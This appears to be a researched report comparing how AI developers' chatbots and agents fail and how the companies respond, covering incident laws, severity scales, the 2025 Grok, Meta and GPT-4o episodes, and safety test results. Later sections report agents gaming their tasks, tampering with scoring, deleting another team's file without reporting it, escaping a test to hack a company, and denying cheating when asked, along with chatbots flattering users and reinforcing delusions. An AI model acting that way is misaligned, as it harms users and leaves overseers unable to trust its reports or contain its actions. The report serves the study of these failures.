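|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | State authorities |
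| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California | State authorities |

The European rules are broader than the American ones, but Mengesha and colleagues criticise the Act's definition of a serious incident for excluding many harms that most people would consider serious. The reports also go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them.

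A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the European rules. Developers that sign it must look for serious incidents involving their models, including in press reports and incident databases, and give users and researchers a clear way to report them. They have two to 15 days to notify the authorities, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute. Each report must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. Developers must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the problem is resolved.

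The AIID lacks almost exactly this information. When the institute looked for the companies' own procedures for reporting serious incidents, it found nothing public from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. All but xAI have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but it is unclear how much they have done so.

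The American state laws would not have covered the best-known episodes of 2025. Grok's antisemitic posts, Meta's rules on flirting with children and the flattering version of GPT-4o were not large enough to count as catastrophes under these laws, and none involved a security breach or a loss of control in the legal sense. An individual suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot wouldn't qualify either. Legislators left these gaps deliberately because they were concerned with much larger disasters, but the laws therefore exclude the harms most often attributed to chatbots.

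Mengesha and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no other jurisdiction required reports of AI incidents. The Future of Life Institute describes a similar requirement in Chinese rules from 2023, under which providers of generative AI must remove illegal content, correct their models and report the matter to the authorities. The two sources may disagree because these rules concern the control of information more than safety. The rules add nothing to the public record of the American developers.

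American securities law is the main exception to the secrecy, because it requires companies with publicly traded shares to describe their important risks in public filings. *Whose Risks Count?* compared 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings. In half of the cases, the company did not mention that type of risk either before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies disclosed fewer than 2% of the specific incidents in these filings. The law requires companies to disclose what would matter to an investor, and a single harmful conversation makes no difference to the value of a company as large as Alphabet.

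A company can warn of a risk without disclosing that it has already happened. In January 2026, Meta warned investors about attacks that manipulate AI agents through their instructions. In April, hackers began getting its AI support assistant to hand over other people's Instagram accounts. Meta revised the warning in its next filing but didn't acknowledge that such attacks had occurred.

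## How severe the episodes were and how well the companies responded

In an incident count, Grok's antisemitic posts have the same weight as a wrong citation by Claude. Comparing the companies therefore also requires judging how much harm each episode did and how well the company responded. Researchers have developed severity scales, but these scales fit chatbots badly. There is no accepted scale for company responses, and the databases contain little information for building one.

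### How the MIT tracker rates harm

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker rates every AIID incident in 13 categories of harm, using five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The original ten categories were later joined by psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or can find out) and child sexual exploitation. These additions matter for chatbots because flattery, delusions and sexualised talk with minors did not clearly fit any of the original ten.

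MIT FutureTech, a research group, surveyed experts using a closely related ten-category scale. Three of its categories show how far apart the levels are.

| Level | Physical harm | Privacy | Toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data | None, or moderately offensive |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Highly offensive content, or harmful misinformation affecting thousands |
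| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Targeted harassment or incitement to violence, affecting thousands |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Data on more than 1 million people | Large coordinated attacks or mass radicalisation |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | Global loss of privacy | Breakdown of society or of shared truth |

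The levels are so wide that one suicide gets the same physical rating as a disaster that kills dozens of people. The labels also differ between scales. On an older scale in the AI Incident Database, an incident was "severe" if it killed or gravely injured a small number of people. The same incident would be only "substantial" on the MIT FutureTech scale. A chart of "severe" incidents is therefore hard to interpret without the scale's definitions.

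Comparing levels across categories is even riskier. On this scale, a leak of identifiable data about 2,000 people gets the same level as 50 deaths. Mylius warns against treating such levels as equivalent, but any single overall rating has to. MIT FutureTech, for example, told its experts to use the highest level whenever a risk could cause several types of harm.

People also disagree about the ratings. In a pilot study described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents in ten categories. Their agreement was 0.31, which researchers usually call "fair", on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Several language models came closer to the reviewers' final agreed ratings than the reviewers had come to each other, but the reviewers had not agreed closely to begin with.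 Mylius had earlier found that the tool departs from human ratings more often in categories that depend on interpreting words than in those that depend on numbers, so its ratings of hate speech are less dependable than its ratings of deaths.

A rating of "negligible" can also mean that nobody reported any harm of that type. A company whose failures happen in private conversations could receive low severity ratings because outsiders know little about the consequences.

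The tracker's most important limit is that it rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harm that builds up across many events. Gomez, Harré and colleagues encountered this problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), when they tested a procedure they had designed for deciding which incidents need an international response. Their ten test cases included the sexualised images that people made with Grok and the psychological harm associated with chatbots. Regulators had clearly treated both as severe, but neither reached level 4 in any one category. Each reached level 3 in several, and the scale offers no way to combine those ratings.

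Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. A single image might rate only 2 or 3, but Gomez and colleagues think the whole pattern deserved a 4 or 5, even though none of the written definitions quite fitted it. They recommend grouping incidents with a common cause before rating them, as EU rules already require banks to do with computer failures. They also suggest a higher rating when victims are especially vulnerable, such as children or people with psychosis. That change would probably affect Meta and OpenAI most.

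### Why slow harms are undercounted

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives some idea of which harms never get a rating. Its researchers classified 1,331 child-related incidents by the main type of harm to the child, where the reports allowed it. Sexualisation was the most common, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation with 131. Only 79 concerned addiction or compulsive use. The researchers also had a code for desensitisation, meaning that a child gradually becomes numb to something disturbing, but found no incidents that fitted it.

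They don't conclude that compulsive use is rarer than sexualisation. Of their incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, which starts from news articles, and the press prefers to cover harms that are sudden, visible or likely to end in court. A fake nude of a pupil has a date, a victim and an image that the police can examine, whereas a teenager who spends a little longer with a chatbot every week produces nothing comparable, and the parents may not notice for months.

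The way researchers classify incidents can also hide slow harms. In one of the study's examples, a 14-year-old died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. The researchers coded the harm as loss of life and recorded his growing attachment only as a fault in the product's design. If he had become isolated and miserable but survived, his case might not have been recorded.

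Companies can miss the same harms because they often test a chatbot one reply at a time. According to the study, a conversation can create emotional dependence over several weeks without any single reply breaking a rule. The study's counts are rough, since the coders' agreement on categories of harm was 0.73 and researchers normally want more than 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions. But sexualisation is four times as common as compulsive use in the data, and coding errors alone probably can't explain a gap that large.

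Developers have much better evidence than the press. Gomez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that a chatbot distorts a user's beliefs or takes over their decisions. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations had severe potential, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. OpenAI's estimates of users in distress cover overlapping problems but use different definitions, so the two companies' figures are not comparable.

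Gomez and colleagues call such problems "standing conditions" because they have no clear beginning or end. They propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud, decide how much they can tolerate, and raise an alarm when losses exceed that level. Developers could monitor harmful conversations in the same way if they first agreed on what to count. Without common definitions, each company would decide for itself what level is normal.

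The undercounting affects the three best-known episodes unequally. Grok's posts were public, so the record probably captures most of what was wrong with them. A user whom GPT-4o encouraged to quit a job or stop trusting a relative may never have connected the decision with the chatbot, and the same is true of a teenager who became attached to one of Meta's companions.

### The three episodes side by side

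The table compares three narrowly defined episodes: Grok's posts of July 2025, Meta's rules on romantic talk with minors, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

| | Grok's posts | Meta's rules | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | Unknown; anyone on X could see the replies | Unknown number of minors | Potentially most of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users |
| Worst documented harm | Praise of Hitler, and rape fantasies about a named man with advice on breaking into his home | Sexual role play with test accounts registered to minors | Praise for apparent delusions and disordered eating, mostly in users' tests |
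| Duration | About 16 hours | Start unknown; ended August 2025 | About five days |
| Origin | Configuration change | Written rule | Training update |

No single row of the table is enough to determine which episode was worst. The GPT-4o update reached the most people, but most of them probably received slightly too much praise for an ordinary question. Grok's posts were much more extreme and had a real target. The known victims of Meta's chatbots in this table are test accounts, but Meta's rules concerned children and were in force for far longer than either of the other failures.

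Many people would also judge a company's failure by how foreseeable the episode was, though this concerns blame rather than severity. Meta has the weakest defense on this point, since its own head of child safety had objected in writing. Reuters also reported, in a passage that Common Dreams quotes, that Zuckerberg scolded managers for launching companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made them boring. That account comes from two unnamed people, and Meta declined to comment on it.

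A simple scoring exercise shows how much the order depends on these choices. Suppose that the worst episode on each criterion gets 3 points, the next gets 2 and the mildest gets 1:

- **Reach:** GPT-4o 3, Grok 2, Meta 1.
- **Intensity:** Grok 3, Meta 2, GPT-4o 1, counting only documented harm.
- **Foreseeability:** Meta 3, Grok 2, GPT-4o 1.

An episode's total is then the sum of its points, each multiplied by the weight of that criterion.

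| Weights | Grok | Meta | GPT-4o | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.67 | Grok |
| 70% on reach | 2.15 | 1.45 | 2.40 | GPT-4o |
| 70% on intensity | 2.70 | 2.00 | 1.30 | Grok |
| 70% on foreseeability | 2.15 | 2.55 | 1.30 | Meta |

Each of the three can rank worst, depending on the weights. The points are also debatable. Meta's single point for reach reflects a lack of data more than a small audience. Someone who thinks sexualised talk with a real child would be worse than anything Grok posted could swap Meta's and Grok's points for intensity, and Meta would then rank worst even with equal weights.

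How broadly an episode is defined matters more than the weights. If Meta's episode includes its AI companions generally, the worst harm becomes the death of the retiree who set out to meet the chatbot "Big sis Billie". OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) treats the chatbot's deception as a direct cause of his death, but he was an adult, so the rules on minors did not contribute to it.

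OpenAI's episode lasted five days if it includes only the faulty update, or nearly two years if it includes GPT-4o's whole record. Michael Lines took his overdose on 28 March 2025, four weeks before the update, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1569* (2026). The database's *Incident 1106* covers reports from March to June 2025 of chatbots that allegedly reinforced delusions. One user, Eugene Torres, reportedly followed ChatGPT's advice to misuse ketamine and cut himself off from other people. If these allegations are true, the update was the mildest part of GPT-4o's record, though it is by far the best documented.

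### Six tests of a response

A company's response is easier to judge than the severity of the harm, because much of the response is public. The following grades are judgements based on six tests, and a reader could reasonably raise or lower several grades by a step.

| Test | What a good response does | xAI | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Stops the harm soon after a clear warning | Fair | Poor | Good |
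| Acknowledgement | Admits the failure openly, without blaming users | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Causal account | Explains what failed and why the checks missed it | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Remedy | Fixes the cause as well as the visible behaviour | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Outside checkability | Lets outsiders verify the explanation and the fix | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Recurrence | Prevents the same cause from producing another failure | Poor | Poor | Fair |

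xAI took the least time to respond, but it only had to switch off a bot, and it did so more than seven hours after the first antisemitic replies that made headlines. OpenAI had to replace the model behind a product with hundreds of millions of users. It reduced the model's flattery on the same day that staff recognised the problem, and had restored the old version by Tuesday. Meta only had to delete a few paragraphs, which it could have done in an afternoon. It deleted them within weeks of hearing from Reuters, but about four months after the Wall Street Journal had published its tests and a year and a half after Meta's own safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots that posed as minors.

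**Acknowledgement.** Altman admitted the problem on 27 April, two days after the rollout finished. VentureBeat (2025) quotes him calling the recent versions "too sycophant-y and annoying" and promising to share what OpenAI learned. OpenAI later said it had made the wrong decision. Musk's first explanation put more of the responsibility on users. He posted that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", according to an article listed under the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1146*. xAI's full apology three days later was much franker.

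Meta confirmed that its document was real and called the passages on children erroneous. Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway later admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder (2025). But Meta said nothing publicly about the guidelines until a journalist had a copy, and it never explained why it left the passage on race in place.

**Causal account.** OpenAI gave the best explanation, because it described both the fault in training and the decision to overrule the testers. But on 28 April Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects", as VentureBeat reported. OpenAI didn't mention a faulty system message in its full account four days later. The system message and the training fault could both have contributed, and engineers often revise a first guess,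 but OpenAI never explained how the two were related.

xAI was more specific about the cause than OpenAI. It quoted the offending instructions and described how it had tested them, as Willison recorded. It said much less about why its monitoring and testing had failed. Musk, who blamed the underlying model, promised that its next version "should be much better", according to Maginative. Meta offered no causal account at all. "Erroneous" describes the passages without explaining who wrote them or why three departments approved them.

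**Remedy.** All three companies fixed the immediate problem. xAI removed the old instructions and said that it had "refactored the entire system", Engadget reported. OpenAI withdrew the update and promised to let testers' doubts block a launch, but the version it restored was already somewhat sycophantic. Meta began with what Otway called "interim changes", which restricted teenagers to characters for education and creativity and excluded others with names such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". Removing the companions from teenagers' accounts in January 2026 was the strongest measure any of the three took. It would have earned a better grade if it had come earlier and been permanent.

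xAI is the easiest company for outsiders to check, because it publishes Grok's system prompts. In February 2025, users found the instruction protecting Musk and Trump, and Babuschkin told critics that "the system is working as it should", according to Fortune (2025). After the South Africa episode in May, Informed Comment (2025) reported that independent researchers had put similar instructions before their own questions and got similar answers. This supported xAI's explanation, although it showed only that such an instruction could cause the behaviour. In July the published prompt was of little help, because the harmful instructions had come from elsewhere in the code.

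OpenAI's account was more detailed but almost impossible to check. After the rollback, nobody outside the company could test the withdrawn version, and OpenAI did not publish the reward signals or the results of its new sycophancy tests. Meta refused to release its revised rules, so outsiders could try the chatbots but could not tell what the company now permitted.

### What recurrence reveals about the post-mortems

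A company may publish a detailed post-mortem because it wants to learn from a failure or because it wants the bad publicity to end, and OpenAI had reasons for both. Georgetown Law describes the update as following a series of decisions that had worried safety experts. OpenAI had dissolved a team working on the control of very advanced AI in 2024. In February 2025 it launched its Deep Research tool before publishing the safety report. Two weeks before the faulty update, according to the Financial Times, it substantially reduced the time and resources for safety testing. OpenAI's post-mortem mentions none of these decisions. A critic could say that the company admitted one bad decision but left out the policy that made such decisions more likely, though nobody has shown that shorter testing caused this failure.

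Meta's lack of a post-mortem is also hard to interpret. New Mexico had been suing Meta over child safety since 2023, and any detailed admission could have been used in court. Meta may have stayed silent as much because of legal risk as because it had little interest in the cause. OpenAI published its account of the April episode before the Raine family sued, so it risked less by being open.

A company's later record is better evidence of how well it responded to a failure than the quality of its writing about it. If the company understood the failure and acted on it, the same cause shouldn't produce another. xAI does badly on this test. In February, May and July 2025, instructions reached Grok without proper review, in July despite the safeguards xAI had promised in May. xAI still called the July posts an isolated incident, according to The Decoder.

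Soon after Grok 4 launched, a user asked it which group was chiefly responsible for mass migration to the West, and it answered "Jews", according to an article collected by the AI Incident Database. xAI had blamed Grok's earlier problems on instructions for the reply bot on X, which doesn't obviously explain an answer from a new model. A single answer to a leading question is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Musk's view that the problem went deeper than the prompt.

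Meta had a warning in April, when the Wall Street Journal published tests that the newspaper had begun in January. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1040*, the company adjusted some safeguards but reportedly continued to allow certain kinds of role play involving minors. In August the database recorded another incident, in which Meta AI on Instagram reportedly took part in role play about suicide and eating disorders with teenagers' accounts. Although the subjects differed, Meta's protections for teenagers failed in both cases once a conversation became role play.

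OpenAI's record is mixed. Among the three companies' best-known episodes, there is no second case of OpenAI releasing a suddenly flattering model despite its testers' doubts. But its decision in August 2025 to restore GPT-4o for subscribers looks somewhat like its April mistake, and reports of the chatbot reinforcing users' delusions continued after the rollback. Judging by its post-mortem, OpenAI therefore seems to have cared about the narrow problem of releasing bad updates, but much less about the wider problem of an agreeable chatbot harming people.

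A quiet period is weaker evidence than a repeated failure. Suppose a company has a serious failure of a particular kind once every two years on average, at random. Even if it changes nothing, its chance of a full year without one is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, while its chance of three or more in six months is only about 0.2%. The second figure overstates the strength of the evidence a little, because people noticed the cluster after the fact. Still, xAI's three failures are good evidence of a lasting problem, whereas OpenAI's year without another such update could easily be luck.

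Anthropic's experience supports the same caution. A company can fix every fault it has found and still be poor at noticing new ones. Anthropic wrote a detailed post-mortem in 2025, but Claude's answers got worse again in 2026 from new causes.

### Shared conversations that became searchable

The three episodes had different causes, so the companies may have responded differently partly because the problems were different. The summer of 2025 allows a closer comparison, because conversations that people had shared from several chatbots appeared in search results. The share feature had the same basic design in each chatbot. When a user pressed the share button, the company created a web page for the conversation. Search engines found some of those pages, so people who had meant to send a conversation to a friend had in effect published it.

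OpenAI had given ChatGPT users an opt-in tick box that made a shared conversation discoverable by search engines. Many people apparently misunderstood what it did. Shortly after the press reported the problem at the end of July, OpenAI removed the option and began working with search engines to take down the pages. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a short-lived experiment that had created too many opportunities for people to share things by accident.

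Forbes reported about three weeks later that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. xAI had not warned users or given them a separate choice about whether search engines could list their shared conversations, though asking search engines not to list a page takes one line of code. It didn't answer Forbes's questions. OpenAI's similar problem had been in the news for weeks by then, so any competitor with a share button had good reason to check its own.

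In September, Forbes found several hundred Claude conversations in Google's results. Anthropic replied that it blocked search engines from crawling those pages, and that the conversations were visible because users had posted the links elsewhere. That is plausible, since a search engine can list an address it finds on another site even when it can't read the page. Anthropic's precaution was therefore incomplete, and its reply put most of the responsibility on users.

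On this evidence, OpenAI responded best, but it had made one of the worse design decisions by building a feature specifically to make private conversations searchable. Anthropic had taken a precaution beforehand and exposed far fewer conversations, though it also had far fewer users. xAI did worst on both counts. The three products were nearly identical, so these differences are harder to attribute to product type than those between Grok's posts and Meta's rules.

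### What companies usually do after an incident

Even a mediocre public explanation is unusual in the industry. Richards and colleagues found that 48 of 962 incidents had tagged responses, with 163 tagged reports in total. The database defines a response as an official public statement from the developer or deployer that directly acknowledges the incident. The researchers read the reports and found that 97% did not meet this definition.

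Most of the failures were reports that either described the reactions of other people, including victims, parents and legislators, or contained a comment that a journalist or regulator had obtained from the company. These comments often blamed a supplier or the user. Only five reports were official statements that the company had volunteered, including Microsoft's post about Tay, an account of a security robot that ran into a toddler, and Google's statement about Gemini's historical images.

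Richards and colleagues found that even in these statements, companies expressed a wish to learn but explained almost nothing about what they had learned. That is too harsh on Google, which published a proper explanation two days after the statement they examined. The explanation was evidently not tagged in the database. Their data also ends in March 2025, before all three of the main episodes.

The tags still had the same weakness afterwards. The database marks Grok's antisemitic posts as "responded", but the two reports it labels as responses are articles from Yahoo and the New York Times, not xAI's own statement. Under the formal definition, xAI and OpenAI both responded in 2025. Stone's comments on Meta's rules would probably not count as a response, because he made them only after Reuters asked.

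In the study, companies also appeared less likely to respond to an incident when it was clear who was responsible. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. The study also found tentative evidence that the victims' status affected the response. Microsoft opened a formal investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed another organisation, but responded to the users who encountered its Tay chatbot with a blog post. These patterns are suggestive at best, because they rest on 48 incidents and unreliable tags.

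Companies are hardly more open with their investors. *Whose Risks Count?* found that companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents. In 845 cases, the company had warned of that type of risk both before and after the incident. Companies left the warning unchanged in 45% of these cases and changed it only in general terms in another 44%. Only 23 incidents, about 1% of the 1,901, led to a revision that mentioned the technology, product or harm involved.

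The study covers only companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so these figures exclude OpenAI and X. Meta had previously disclosed the relevant type of risk for 41% of its incidents, compared with 93% at Tesla. The researchers found that Meta, Alphabet and Snap mostly don't disclose the risk that people will rely on their chatbots too much or use them unsafely, although Tesla discloses the equivalent risk for its driver-assistance systems.

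*Whose Risks Count?* also found little sign that disclosure alone made companies act. Its examples of real changes followed pressure from courts, regulators or the press. In late 2021, for example, Meta switched off face recognition on Facebook after agreeing to pay $650 million to settle a privacy case in Illinois.

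## How the developers' models compare under the same tests

Incident counts, severity ratings and judgements of a company's response all depend on what became public. When researchers give every developer's model the same prompts and score all the answers, user numbers and press coverage can't affect the result. The share of bad answers is then each model's harm rate for those prompts.

The prompts aren't a sample of real use, however. Suppose one model mishandles 20% of test questions about a conspiracy theory and another mishandles 5%. If the second model's users raise the subject ten times as often, that model will give two and a half times as many bad answers per user as the first.

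### Antisemitic and extremist content

Between August and October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) tested six AI models on topics close to the subject of Grok's Hitler posts. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports more than 25,000 chats on 37 topics. Some topics were traditional antisemitic claims, such as that Jews control the media. Others concerned hostility to Zionism or the conspiracy theories of extremist movements across the political spectrum.

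The researchers used survey questions, open-ended prompts, multi-step conversations, documents to summarise and images to interpret, aiming to imitate average users rather than people trying to break the model. In one task, they asked for a summary of an article denying the Holocaust, with talking points to support it. JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* reported that a model scored higher if it refused and explained why, and lower if it complied. The article also reported the overall scores.

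| Model | Developer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | 80 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 57 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | Google | 49 |
| Llama | Meta | 31 |
| Grok | xAI | 21 |

If the ADL divided the chats evenly, each model had about 4,200. If those chats were independent, chance would rarely move a score by more than two points. The real margin of error is wider because many chats covered the same topic, but it can't explain the 59-point gap between Claude and Grok. The one-point gap between DeepSeek and Gemini is too small to distinguish from chance.

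Grok therefore did worst on the subject of xAI's best-known scandal, in a test where scale and press attention couldn't affect the results. Before the ADL began testing, xAI had removed the old instructions it blamed for the July posts, but Grok still scored 21. Either the model itself was weak in this area, as Musk suspected, or other instructions were still causing the problem.

The ADL mostly measured whether a model recognises hateful claims and rebuts them, rather than repeating the events of July, when users baited a public bot. Grok was especially weak at keeping track of context in long conversations and at analysing harmful images and documents, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots*. Those weaknesses made it a poor choice for a bot that had to reply to threads full of other people's posts and pictures.

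Llama scored only ten points higher than Grok, yet none of Meta's best-known chatbot scandals concerned antisemitism. This fits the product explanation well, since Meta's assistant mostly answers people in private, whereas Grok's replies on X were public.

All six models had gaps. On average they did worst when summarising documents, and some produced arguments that Jews control the financial system without any counterargument. The overall scores depend partly on the ADL's definitions. People disagree about how far hostility to Zionism amounts to antisemitism, and a model that gave both sides might lose points. That could affect the middle of the table, but helping a user argue for Holocaust denial is a failure under almost any definition.

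These tests partly overlap with the incident record, because the OECD monitor lists some of them as incidents or hazards. It has an entry for this test, OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026), and another for an earlier ADL test of fewer models, OECD's *ADL Uncovers Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias in Major AI Models* (2025), which names GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. A developer can therefore get an entry because a campaign group chose to test its model, and anyone who compares the test with the monitor is partly comparing the test with itself.

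In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the ADL tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with eight prompts in English and Persian, collecting 800 responses. All four were worse at rejecting antisemitic claims in Persian, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL*. When the researchers used a derogatory Persian term to ask whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", the models' Persian answers tended to treat it as an ordinary political question. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones. Grok's sources included a Star Trek fan account on X. A good score in English is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats users in other languages. Those users' complaints are also less likely to reach an English-language database.

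### Flattery and conversations with teenagers

The failures behind the GPT-4o and Meta episodes are harder to test equally across developers. The clinicians who worked with OpenAI in October 2025 compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, so their results show whether OpenAI improved but not whether it did better than Google. The Wall Street Journal investigated sexual role play with Meta's chatbots, so its findings can't be used to rank the developers either.

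General safety benchmarks don't fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on several, including two from Stanford University and a set from the Center for AI Safety. They cover areas such as fairness, resistance to misuse and honesty under pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic had the strongest results, although OpenAI faces the best-known lawsuits over suicides. The institute recommends treating a benchmark score as a floor and warns that benchmarks probably understate real harm, missing outcomes such as psychosis, self-harm and wrongful deaths.

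One of the institute's expert reviewers offered a reason for the mismatch. The reviewer argued that in cases of psychosis and suicide, alignment is arguably "working 'too well'", because the model goes along with what the user wants. Many safety tests check whether a model refuses a forbidden request, such as one for help with a weapon. A user with a delusion may never make one, and the chatbot can do harm by agreeing with them. To detect this, a tester would have to play a user who persists through a long conversation, then judge the conversation as a whole.

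Testing how chatbots treat teenagers also requires the finished product, because age settings, parental controls and the choice of characters are not part of the language model. For example, Meta's removal of AI companions from teenagers' accounts would not have changed Llama's scores on tests of the model alone.

### Agents that cheat at their tasks

By 2026, developers were also selling agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 tests that it runs on models from many developers. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to appear successful without doing the task properly.

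According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in storage that several teams shared, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

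| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Open models from Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

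The differences between the models that cheated least are uncertain. If each scenario had only one variant, each model had about 125 runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% means it cheated once. That would be compatible with a long-run rate of up to about 4%, while Claude's 4.1% would be compatible with a rate from about 1% to 9%. These results therefore don't establish that Claude cheats five times as often as Astra. Chance can't explain the much higher rates of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in at least half of their runs.

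The scenarios are artificial and the damage in them is imaginary. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the usual argument for taking them seriously, that a model that cheats when the stakes are low may also cheat when they are high. This argument has some experimental support. InternetUA cites research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

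In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Five months later, OpenAI's newest model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem by then, or Gray Swan's scenarios may not resemble the conditions that led to the break-in, and one good result isn't enough to tell which.

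A British test from the same summer produced a different ranking. The AI Security Institute, a government body, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models a series of hacking exercises, each of which required finding a hidden string of letters and numbers in a simulated system. The institute counted it as cheating if a model broke the rules, for example by searching the internet for an existing solution or attacking a computer outside the exercise. All five models cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

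*最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. OpenAI's other two models did so in 12.6% and 11.4% of runs, and Anthropic's in 9.1% and 7.8%. Anthropic's models therefore did somewhat better than OpenAI's in July, while OpenAI's best model did better than Anthropic's in December. The two tests used different models, tasks and definitions of cheating, so their results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to say which company trains the more honest agents.

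The institute concluded that cheating depends largely on a developer's training techniques, not only on how capable the model is. If so, developers can reduce it, and a very high rate of cheating is some evidence about their priorities.

### Two very different models from Google

The cheating rates of Google's two models differ by 54.8 percentage points, more than the 50.1 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7, so nobody could predict from the developer alone whether a Google model would cheat rarely or most of the time. Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, and Gemini 3.8 belongs to an older generation than Gemini 4. Either difference might explain the gap.

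Google also has no single cheating rate, because the rate depends on how much people use each model. If customers gave 90% of their tasks to Flash and 10% to Neon, and real tasks resembled Gray Swan's, the agents would cheat on about 57% of tasks. With the shares reversed, they would cheat on about 13%. Incident databases have the same problem when they file every incident under "Gemini" or "ChatGPT".

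This counts against the simplest form of the care explanation, but a company can be careful with its flagship and much less so with its cheaper products. Google chose to offer both models and is responsible for the worse one too. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be a strange coincidence if company practice made no difference.

### From models to products and companies

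A language model's test score does not always reflect how the product built on it behaves. A tester who questioned the private version of Grok on 8 July 2025 would probably have found nothing resembling the Hitler posts. Testing the models also could not have shown that Meta's staff had approved rules allowing romantic talk with children, or that OpenAI's managers had overruled their testers.

Models also change quickly. The ADL described its results as capturing "a moment in time", and its test began after xAI had corrected the July fault and OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering update. The agents in Gray Swan's test are more than a year newer than the chatbots in those episodes, so their scores are evidence about 2025 only if a developer's habits last from one model to the next. Grok's poor results in both tests, on unrelated tasks and more than a year apart, fit that idea, but Google's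 results are a reason not to rely on it.

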